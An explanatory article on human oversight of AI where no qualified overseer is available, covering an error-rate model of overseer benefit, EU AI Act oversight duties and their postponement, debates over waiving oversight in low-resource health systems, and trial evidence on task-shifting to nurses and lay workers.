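# Human oversight of AI when no qualified human overseer is available

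## What an overseer does and what makes one qualified

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. Lawmakers, hospitals and AI developers rely on it as a safeguard. It requires someone who can tell when something is wrong, and many places that now use AI have no such person.

A clinical officer in Kenya has a three-year diploma and sees patients without a doctor. Suppose she examines a feverish child and types up her findings, and an AI adviser built on a large language model (software that learns from vast amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language) recommends a drug she had not considered. She can follow the advice or ignore it, but her training did not teach her enough about the drug to know which she should do. Some of the advice in such clinics is dangerous. *From model failure to system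 harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 1,469 consultations in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes and 48 did not.

### The jobs of an overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, someone has to assign the role and train the person who fills it, so a bystander who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer. An overseer, then, is whoever checks an AI system's output and can accept, change or stop it. A mechanism, such as a program that checks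 proofs, can also fill the role. In the narrower "human in the loop" arrangement, a person must review an output before it takes effect.

People often put a human in the loop without saying what the human is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law article, lists nine possible purposes, including slowing a process down and preserving somebody's job. Where qualified people are scarce, an overseer's four most important functions are catching errors, stopping harm, bearing responsibility, and producing a record to learn from.

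Catching errors is the obvious one. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a computer system accuse people of fraud and start taking money from their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found 93% of the accusations wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong, which is better and still dreadful. (The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the reviewers contributed.)

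Stopping harm is a separate job because it does not always require knowing the right answer. A worker can hit the stop button on a robot about to injure a colleague without knowing what the robot should have done instead. An output with no errors can also cause harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of a screening threshold that finds more true cases but sends specialists more patients than they can see, so everybody waits longer.

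A person can be held responsible without having had a real chance to do either of those jobs. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The wrong station was steering the ship, and neither helmsman realised it because the notice showing this was so small. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount, but nobody who developed or deployed the navigation system faced any known consequences.

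Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose incident reports that record the software version, the output, what the user did with it and what happened next. They also want a count of how often the system was used, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

An oversight arrangement may do one of these jobs well and another not at all. A doctor who reviews a sample of last month's AI decisions produces a record and may carry responsibility, but she reads the cases too late to prevent any harm in them.

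### Knowledge, time and authority

A qualified overseer has the knowledge to recognise a wrong output, the time to look, and the authority to act. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) give a slightly different list of what an effective overseer needs: causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and fitting intentions. Intentions matter because a person may be able to do the job and not want to. The European Union's AI Act makes appointing competent overseers a legal duty, which takes effect for a first group of high-risk systems on 2 December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

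An overseer needs enough knowledge to correct an error as well as notice it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports how often a clinical AI system had fixed its first error by the next checkpoint in a set of hospital cases: 24% of the time with no intervention, 26% after a bare rejection, and 74% after a structured correction. An overseer who could only say "no" was therefore of almost no use in that setting. However, a new and potentially harmful problem followed 28% of corrections, compared with 19% of bare rejections, and annotators rated only 72% of the corrections clinically valid.

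Training also doesn't help an overseer who lacks information. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core. One instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core.

Shortage of time is easiest to see among clinicians who use hospital prescribing software, which warns them about dangerous drug orders. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Workload and repeated exposure to alerts are among the causes of this "alert fatigue". The override rate alone does not show how many of the dismissed alerts mattered.

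An overseer lacks authority when her options are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that her organisation disregards by default.

A qualified overseer can be lacking in three ways:

- Nobody is there, as when a patient consults a chatbot at home.
- Somebody is there but knows less than the model, like the clinical officer with the unfamiliar drug.
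- A fully trained person is there but has too many outputs to look at any of them properly.

Lack of authority, lack of time and lack of knowledge call for different remedies. An employer can grant authority with a memo and give overseers more time by hiring more people, if there is anyone to hire. Knowledge takes years to build, and extra time helps an untrained overseer only with what she can look up. But an untrained or overloaded overseer is hard to tell from a qualified one from the outside, because an inspector who checks only for a human in the loop will find one in either case. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in such cases, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

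### When an overseer lowers the error rate

An overseer's review can do harm as well as good, because an overseer who can change wrong outputs can also change right ones.

Suppose that the model errs at rate *e*. The overseer corrects a share *c* of the errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right outputs. Two groups of errors remain after her review: the ones she failed to correct, *e*(1 − *c*), and the ones she introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is their sum:

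*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her the rate would have been *e*. She therefore improves matters only if

*e*·*c* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

which is to say, only if she removes more errors than she adds. Dividing by (1 − *e*) gives the largest share of right outputs that she can afford to overturn, *f* < *c*·*e*/(1 − *e*). For an overseer who corrects half of the model's errors, the limits are as follows.

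| Model's error rate (*e*) | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors she corrects (*c* = 50%) | Right outputs per 1,000 | Share of right outputs she must stay below (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |

With the most accurate of these models, she adds more errors than she corrects if she wrongly overturns six of 990 correct outputs. The assumed correction rate of 50% may also be too high. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations, so they corrected at most 43% of the wrong suggestions.

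*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity for chains of language models in which one call revises the output of another. The identity is simple arithmetic and holds for any check where answers can be compared before and after. In one of the paper's experiments, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after being shown a worked solution from a weaker model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was instead shown Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

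The formula also gives different results for an overseer who knows too little and one who is too busy. On a yes-or-no question, an overseer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones but overturns some anyway has equal *c* and *f*, so she helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time. An overseer who has no time to look and approves everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate does not change.

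Automation bias pushes people towards that second condition. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere.

The change of sign appears in real data. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, classify recorded heart sounds with help from an AI system that grew steadily worse. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians who used it were right 81% of the time. By the formula, even if they corrected none of the AI's errors, they must have overturned at least 9.5% of its right outputs, which is above the 5.6%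 limit on *f* for an overseer with a *c* of 50%. Once the AI's accuracy dropped to 60% and below, the physicians did better than the AI alone, but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its advice. Only 12.5% reported afterwards that they had noticed the decline.

Schlicker and colleagues describe two possible tests of successful oversight: the person and machine together do better than the machine alone, or they do at least as well as the person unaided. In a clinic without a doctor, the second test compares the pair with a clinical officer working alone, whose performance is usually a lower bar than a specialist's.

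Few studies allow the first test. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in health care. Of these, 67 were studies of diagnosis that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of the 67 also reported how the AI performed by itself. Even the totals before and after a review are not enough to calculate *c* and *f*. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen. Determining which happened would require a record of each answer before and after the review.

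### What the formula leaves out

An error rate gives every error the same weight, although some errors are far more harmful than others. If the errors that an overseer corrects are on average ten times as harmful as those she introduces, her limit for *f* at a 1% error rate rises from 0.5% to about 5%. A cautious overseer who overturns many correct outputs may therefore be worth having where the model's rare mistakes can kill and her own lead only to a repeat visit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts uses of AI into tiers, with uses that risk irreversible harm in the top tier and easily checked work such as information retrieval in the lowest.

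Review also costs money, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when it is worth paying for. Let *q* be the probability that an output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *k* the cost of a review, and *r* the probability that an error remains after review. The expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* if the output is accepted at once and *k* + *rL* if it is reviewed, so review is worthwhile only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*. If an error is fifty times as costly as a review and the reviewer is good (*r* = 2%), any output with less than a 96% chance of being right is worth reviewing. With a poor reviewer (*r* = 30%), the cut-off drops to 68%, and outputs more likely than that to be right are better accepted without review.

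Both calculations use fixed rates for the overseer, but those rates are unlikely to stay fixed. As a model improves, its remaining errors may well be the hardest to spot, in which case *c* falls along with *e*. The calculations also leave out deterrence and documentation. A developer or user who expects a check may take more care beforehand, which lowers *e*, and an overseer who records each correction shows the developer what to repair. She might be useful in both ways even if her corrections did barely more good than harm.

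### What can stand in for a qualified overseer

Health systems were short of doctors long before AI, and responded with task-shifting, which moves work from doctors to staff with shorter training. These staff pass difficult cases up to someone more qualified (escalation). Much medical AI now goes to the same staff. Some other arrangements don't require an expert when a decision is made, and rely instead on limits set in advance or on retrospective review, in which a qualified person checks decisions after they have taken effect, while others leave the judgement to the patient.

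AI researchers study how to oversee models that may come to know more than any available judge. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger AI system. One such method is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Mathematicians have gone furthest in automating the checking itself. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, verifies every step of a formally written proof, so the human reader only has to check that the theorem it proves is the one they wanted.

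## Laws that require a competent overseer, and places that have none

The European Union's AI Act is a detailed attempt to require qualified human oversight by law. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used in listed areas such as hiring, policing and the triage of emergency patients. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, its deployer. The Act does not bind a clinic in Kenya, but if a country such as Kenya copied it, many clinics there could not supply the required overseer. Researchers disagree about whether such countries should require one anyway.

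### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 is a duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
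- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

An overseer could have all these abilities and still not know whether a particular output is right, as in the case of the clinical officer with the unfamiliar drug.

Article 26(2) covers that knowledge. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the people a deployer appoints must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers knowledge and authority, but covers time only if "support" includes it. The article also doesn't specify how much competence is necessary. Technical standards might have filled that gap, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies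 missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards, on quality management.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. How much the second person helps depends on how independent their errors are. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both would confirm only 4%. If the same blurred photograph misleads both, the second person adds little. Requiring two confirmations can also block more true matches, up to 20% if each reviewer rejects 10%.

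EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate. A government short of reviewers can therefore lawfully avoid the rule in areas where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### When the duties apply

No hospital or employer has to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system and when it first reached the market.

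| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Used in a listed area, such as emergency triage or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by the relevant date, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already on the market by the relevant date, and intended for anyone else | Only after a significant change to the design |

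The exemption for older systems covers every unit of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy diagnostic software in 2030 and have no duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer, if the maker first sold that model in the EU before August 2028 and has not significantly changed its design.

The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for AI in regulated products where other product law protects people equally well. These include the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. Medical software might therefore face lighter design rules for oversight, while hospitals would still have to appoint a competent overseer.

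The Omnibus weakened a related duty that already applies. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### What a deployer with no competent person may do

Article 26 has no exception for a deployer that cannot find a competent overseer. It lets deployers organise their own resources, however, and does not require the overseer to be an employee, work on site or approve each output before it takes effect. A small hospital could probably appoint a radiologist who works remotely for several hospitals, if the provider's instructions allow it and the arrangement suits the risk. The Act does not limit how many hospitals she could cover, though with too many she could not oversee the system properly.

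Appointing someone unqualified would not satisfy Article 26, nor would it take the system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this is because a human reviewer does not change the purpose or the area for which the provider intended the system.

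The hospital could choose a tool that is not high-risk. But if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to build its own agent for a high-risk purpose, it can take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

Removing the human altogether can conflict with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a nurse who always accepts a diagnostic program's answer might not count as human involvement.

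Patients have no specific right to refuse an automated medical decision. The AI Act doesn't give them one, so Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, proposes reading Article 22 of the GDPR so that it protects them. She also points out that refusal is useless in practice where no treatment without AI is available, as is usually the case for patients in places with no doctor.

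Once the duties apply, the law requires the hospital to do without the system if it can neither find an overseer nor use a tool that does not need one.

### What the World Health Organization asks

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives governments non-binding advice. In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, it recommends that people remain in control of medical decisions, with points of human supervision during both the development and use of a system. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) lists the WHO, the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration among the bodies recommending that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. But the WHO also recommends software that can replace a human reader of chest X-rays for tuberculosis, so it does not consider expert review of every output essential.

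### The case for waiving the requirement

Legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa argued in 2024 that requiring a competent human overseer is impractical in the places where AI could do the most good. Health workers in rural Nigeria have used an app to detect birth asphyxia (a newborn's lack of oxygen) because there is no specialist to do it. A law requiring a specialist to check the app would prevent them from using it.

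Their alternative rests on the human right to science, which entitles everyone to benefit from scientific progress. They read this right as requiring governments to remove rules that unjustifiably keep people from useful applications, make sure those applications are safe, and provide a legal remedy when one causes harm. A public body would test and certify the AI before anyone used it, so the duty of oversight would pass from the clinician to the state.

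The AI Act does not require a competent overseer to be a medical expert, though the argument depends on that assumption. If a few weeks of training on one tool could make a nurse competent to oversee it, much of the conflict between safety and access would disappear. Trials would need to test whether such training is enough, and the answer probably differs between a tool that measures one thing and a chatbot that will discuss any illness.

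But if only experts can oversee the AI adequately, the effect of a waiver depends on how widely it applies. Suppose clinics mishandle 30% of cases without AI, 15% with AI but no expert, and 10% with both. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Where the law requires an expert, patients whom no expert can reach are treated without AI, so 30% of their cases are mishandled.

| Rule | Cases mishandled if experts reach 40% of patients | Cases mishandled if experts reach 80% of patients |
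|---|---|---|
| Expert required everywhere | 22% | 14% |
| Requirement waived only where there is no expert | 13% | 11% |
| Requirement waived everywhere, and clinics drop their experts | 15% | 15% |

A waiver confined to places with no expert lowers the error rate whenever AI without an expert does better than the clinic did before. A waiver for everyone can raise it, because clinics that have experts may stop paying for them. In algebra, let *u* be the error rate without AI, *a* the rate with AI but no expert, *o* the rate with both, and *r* the share of patients whom experts can reach. Requiring an expert everywhere then beats a general waiver if

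*r* > (*u* − *a*)/(*u* − *o*)

which in this example means 75%.

The most useful evidence would therefore come from a trial comparing AI with existing care in clinics that have no expert. Researchers would have to count serious harm separately, since average outcomes can improve even if a few patients die from mistakes a nurse would not have made. Results from a well-staffed hospital would not establish whether AI improves care in these clinics, because the patients and the alternative to AI are different.

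Certification can provide an estimate of *a* before a system goes into use. It cannot detect individual errors while a nurse is using the system, and it will miss a later decline unless somebody keeps testing. A country that is short of doctors may also be short of people who can test medical AI, although it could manage with far fewer testers than doctors.

### Whether the review does anything

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues object to the requirement even where clinicians are available. In a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpts for the health network HIFA, they call human review of medical AI more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. They argue that clinicians lack the time and freedom to question a system's output, and that a reviewer who sees one patient at a time is badly placed to notice that the system fails one group of patients more often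 than another. They consider oversight models that assume somebody is always available "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in poorer countries, where each clinician has very many patients.

They want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the power to suspend harmful ones.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues show how liability can distort a clinician's judgement by making it safer for her to agree with an AI, even when that is worse for the patient. A specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and considers it harmless, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

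Some experimental evidence supports the claim that review is weak. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which the AI grew steadily worse. Only 37.5% of the physicians said that it had deteriorated, even when the researchers asked them directly. Making physicians record their own judgement before they saw the AI's, a common proposal for reducing automation bias, did not help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those physicians were right 52% of the time, against 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. However, this was a laboratory task, and the AI's failure was unusually abrupt.

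Even so, the Michigan fraud cases suggest that "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. Review seems to be unreliable rather than useless, and how unreliable depends on the task.

Moving liability from clinicians to developers and hospitals might help however good the reviewers are, because a developer can make the model more accurate and a hospital can give its staff more time, while a clinician can do neither. But a bankrupt clinic cannot compensate anyone, and a developer facing large claims may stay out of poor countries. Researchers would need to compare similar hospitals before and after a change in liability to find out which effect is larger, looking at error rates, how often clinicians override wrong advice, and whether developers withdraw their products.

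Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the human who reviews it. Green proposed that the agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it.

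This criticism applies only partly to the AI Act, because a high-risk system with a human reviewer must still meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. It applies more to Article 22 of the GDPR, because adding a person to the process can take a decision outside the rule. Researchers could test Green's claim about legitimacy directly by looking for systems that agencies had rejected as too inaccurate and then adopted, without improving them, once someone added a reviewer.

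His demand for evidence is reasonable but hard to meet. If a model errs 1% of the time, a trial of 5,000 outputs will contain about 50 errors. If the overseer corrects 25 of them, her true correction rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 36% and 64%. The trial would also need an expert to establish which outputs were wrong, and the clinic has none. But whoever runs the trial could hire an expert from elsewhere for a limited period, whereas the clinic would need one every day.

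### The case for keeping the requirement

Some defenders of the requirement would keep it even where the machine outperforms the overseer. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They argue that a clinician must still be accountable for treatment because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the result, and a machine cannot do any of this, however accurate it becomes.

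This is a good reason to make someone answerable, but not to choose whoever is closest to the patient. The captain of the USS John McCain was answerable for a steering system he had not designed, and punishing him did not repair it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), written at a teaching hospital in Ghana, separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, including who monitors it, who investigates incidents and how patients obtain redress. Under such a scheme, a clinic could have someone answerable for every stage without an expert on site.

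A study could compare Agyei's division of responsibility with the usual arrangement, in which the clinician is accountable for everything. It would record whether patients harmed by an error received an explanation and compensation, and whether anyone fixed the fault. If patients fare as well when an institution is accountable, accountability is not a reason to require an expert at the bedside.

The other defence is that waiving the requirement only for poor regions would give patients there weaker protection than patients in Paris, even though the same companies often supply both. Those companies could try out unfinished products on people who have little chance of suing them. A waiver justified by a shortage of doctors may also last longer than intended, because a health ministry with an AI system in every clinic has less reason to pay for training more of them.

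Supporters of a waiver can reply that requiring a doctor to check the AI does nothing for a patient in a village with no doctor. This reply is strong when the alternative to AI is no care, but weaker when a remote doctor could check the difficult cases at modest cost, because the patient then loses a protection that was available. Waivers also exist in rich countries. In the United States, Utah has waived some of its rules so that an AI system can renew prescriptions.

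The fear that waivers become permanent is easier to check than most claims in this dispute. A government could give each waiver an end date and publish how many clinicians it trains and how many patients the AI harms while the waiver lasts. If training falls in regions with a waiver but not elsewhere, the defenders are right about the danger, even if the AI performs well.

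## Health care without enough doctors: nurses, clinical officers and lay workers

Researchers have run trials to measure what happened to patients when health ministries shifted doctors' tasks to other staff. These trials are the best evidence on replacing a qualified person with a less qualified one. But almost all of this evidence is about workers who do a task themselves, whereas an overseer of AI has to check the AI's work.

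Task-shifting became international policy because too few people could prescribe HIV drugs. WHO's *Global health leaders convene to tackle HIV/AIDS and health worker crises* (2008) announced the first international conference on the subject, which opened in Addis Ababa that January. WHO's guidelines from the same year recommend that countries define which tasks each kind of worker may do, train and certify workers for those tasks, and keep supervising them.

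Clinical officers have the most training of the workers who replace doctors, and in some countries they give anaesthetics and operate. Governments first posted them as a stopgap and then came to depend on them. *A comparison of clinical officers with medical doctors* (Wilson, Lissauer and colleagues, 2011) describes how much their training varies. In Malawi and Mozambique it took three years plus a year as an intern or in surgical training, while in Burkina Faso a nurse took a two-year course and then six months of emergency surgery before she could perform a caesarean. Only five of 47 sub-Saharan countries allowed clinical officers to perform caesareans. Lay workers have the least training, in some cases about a week.

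### A protocol in place of expertise

A worker with short training can do some of a doctor's work if somebody has made the difficult judgements in advance and written them down. The best-known example is the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), which WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, introduced in the 1990s. A nurse who uses it for a child between two months and five years old works through a fixed sequence:

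1. She looks for general danger signs. If the child cannot drink, vomits everything, has had convulsions, or is unusually sleepy or unconscious, she refers the child to hospital urgently.
2. She asks about cough, diarrhoea, fever and ear problems, and examines the child for each one present. For a cough she counts breaths for a full minute. Fifty or more is fast for a baby under a year old, and forty or more for an older child.
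3. She finds the combination of signs on a colour-coded chart. Pink means urgent referral, yellow means treatment at the clinic, and green means care at home.
4. She gives the drug on the chart at the dose for the child's weight, tells the parent which signs mean coming straight back, and sets a date for a follow-up visit.

Last Mile Health, an organisation that supports community health workers in Africa, gives the example of a child whose symptoms could be malaria or pneumonia. A nurse with the IMCI chart doesn't have to choose between them. She gives an antibiotic if the child is breathing fast, a malaria drug if a malaria test is positive, and both if both are true.

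Some children with fast breathing have only a virus and get an antibiotic they do not need. The protocol's designers accepted this because untreated pneumonia can kill. A child whose illness is not on the chart depends on the danger signs and the follow-up visit, so the protocol works best where a few common illnesses cause most of the deaths.

It also works only if people follow it. According to Last Mile Health, community health workers in Ethiopia were managing only about a third of cases correctly.

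### How nurses came to prescribe HIV drugs in the Free State

A programme in the Free State, a South African province, illustrates the other parts of task-shifting. Nurses there ran the clinics and prepared patients for HIV treatment, but only doctors could prescribe the drugs, and many patients died waiting for a doctor. The province wanted nurses to prescribe, but some doubted that they could do so safely. *Implementing nurse-initiated and managed antiretroviral treatment (NIMART) in South Africa* recounts that the province therefore introduced the change as a randomised trial called STRETCH. *Task shifting of antiretroviral treatment from doctors to primary-care nurses* (Fairall, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked.

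The province began by restricting the tasks nurses could do. They could start the standard first combination of drugs and renew prescriptions, in both cases only for patients who met written criteria. They could not tailor or change a combination, or prescribe the second-line drugs that patients need when the first ones fail. The province registered 103 nurses by name for this work.

Each nurse had a guideline with algorithms for starting treatment, monitoring it and recognising patients who needed a doctor. Nurses attended at least four training sessions at their own clinics, taught by nurse managers who had taken an extra two-and-a-half-day course.

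Nurses took on the new duties in phases. After the training, they first took over renewals for patients already on treatment, and later they started new patients on it. Each clinic moved through the phases at its own pace, and two of the 16 never reached the last one because of problems with staffing and drug deliveries.

Twenty-four doctors, about one for every four nurses, supported the nurses and took on the patients who did not meet the criteria. Most of these clinics had no doctor on site to start treatment, so the doctors supervised from a distance.

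The researchers audited individual decisions by the staff by linking clinic records to laboratory results, hospital admissions and the national death register. Patients in these clinics changed drugs more often than patients elsewhere, but the extra changes were probably justified. Of the 61 patients who switched to a different drug regimen, 77% had a laboratory result showing that the virus was active again, compared with 74% of the 27 who switched in the comparison clinics. A health department with no research team would have to build such an audit itself.

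### What the HIV trials found

An earlier trial, reported in *Nurse versus doctor management of HIV-infected patients receiving antiretroviral therapy (CIPRA-SA)* (2010), tested a smaller change. Researchers randomly assigned 812 patients at two South African clinics to monitoring by a nurse or by a doctor. It was a non-inferiority trial, meaning the researchers decided beforehand how much worse the nurses could do and still be an acceptable replacement. They set the limit at a treatment failure rate 1.4 times the doctors'. The nurses met this standard because the ratio was 1.09 and its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data), 0.89 to 1.33, was entirely below the limit.

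The trial counted deaths, uncontrolled virus, serious side effects and patients who stopped coming as failures. Only 21 of the 371 failures were deaths, ten among the nurses' patients and eleven among the doctors'. The trial was therefore far too small to show that nurses prevent deaths as well as doctors do. It gives better evidence on keeping patients in care and managing their drugs.

The nurses also had a good deal of help. aidsmap's *Nurse management of ART matches doctor care in South African trial* reports that a doctor had started every patient's treatment, and that the researchers excluded anyone with a newly diagnosed opportunistic infection (one that takes advantage of a weakened immune system). The doctors they were compared with were not HIV specialists. Both groups were new to the drugs and received similar training, and Pambazuka's *South Africa* (2010) adds that experienced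 clinicians were on call throughout to answer both groups' questions. The nurses did about as well as these inexperienced doctors, but everyone in the trial could consult a qualified person.

STRETCH was much larger and closer to ordinary practice. Fairall and colleagues randomly assigned 31 clinics to let nurses prescribe or to continue as before. Among patients already on treatment, 71% at the nurse-prescribing clinics and 70% at the other clinics had the virus under control a year later. The confidence interval for the difference was well within the six-point limit the researchers had set in advance.

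The results for patients not yet on treatment were less clear. The researchers had hoped nurses would shorten the wait for treatment and so reduce deaths. Over 12 to 18 months, 18.5% of 5,390 patients died at the nurse-prescribing clinics and 19.3% of 3,862 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The nurse-prescribing clinics found tuberculosis in more of these patients (20%, compared with 13% at the other clinics) and kept slightly more of them in care.

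However, nurses started treatment for only 26% of the patients who began it at their clinics. Many hesitated to start treatment while they could still refer the patient to a doctor. The province also ran out of money for the drugs for three months, and it sent more doctors to the comparison clinics. By the middle of the trial, 73% of the comparison clinics had a doctor on site, compared with 44% of the nurse-prescribing clinics. STRETCH is therefore good evidence that nurses can safely renew prescriptions, but weak evidence about nurses who start treatment alone. The nurses' results are more impressive given the difference in staffing, because their clinics did about as well as clinics that had more doctors.

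South Africa allowed nurses to start and manage HIV treatment from 2010. *Treatment Outcomes and Costs of Providing Antiretroviral Therapy* (2016) compares matched patients at one primary clinic and one hospital clinic under the new rules. After a year, 76.5% of patients at the primary clinic and 74.2% at the hospital were alive and in care. The annual cost per patient alive and in care was $238 at the primary clinic and $428 at the hospital. The study covered only two sites and did not randomly assign patients to them.

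### Lay counsellors in Zimbabwe

In Harare's Friendship Bench programme, lay workers sit with patients on a bench outside a clinic and help them work through a problem step by step. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) describes the programme's pilot, in which the workers had eight days of training in screening for common mental disorders and delivering the therapy.

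Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 24 clinics (*Effect of a Primary Care–Based Psychological Intervention*, 2016). Six months later, 13.7% of patients who had used the bench had symptoms of depression, compared with 49.9% of those who had received standard care plus education and support. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* describes a later analysis that found similar benefits for patients who had reported suicidal thoughts, for whom a counsellor's mistake could be most serious.

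This effect is much larger than any in the HIV trials, but the comparison was also easier. The HIV nurses had to match doctors, while the lay counsellors had to improve on a service that offered little treatment for depression. The trial therefore does not show that lay counsellors do as well as psychologists. That hardly matters for a ministry with almost no psychologists, because patients would not have seen one anyway.

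The benefit has not appeared everywhere. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* lists a 2023 trial of the Friendship Bench among Zimbabweans with HIV in which depression, distress, use of HIV drugs and control of the virus had not improved after 12 months. About 88% of participants had attended all six sessions, so poor attendance does not explain the result. The benefit may fade between six months and a year, or the programme may suit some groups better than others.

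### Caesareans by clinical officers

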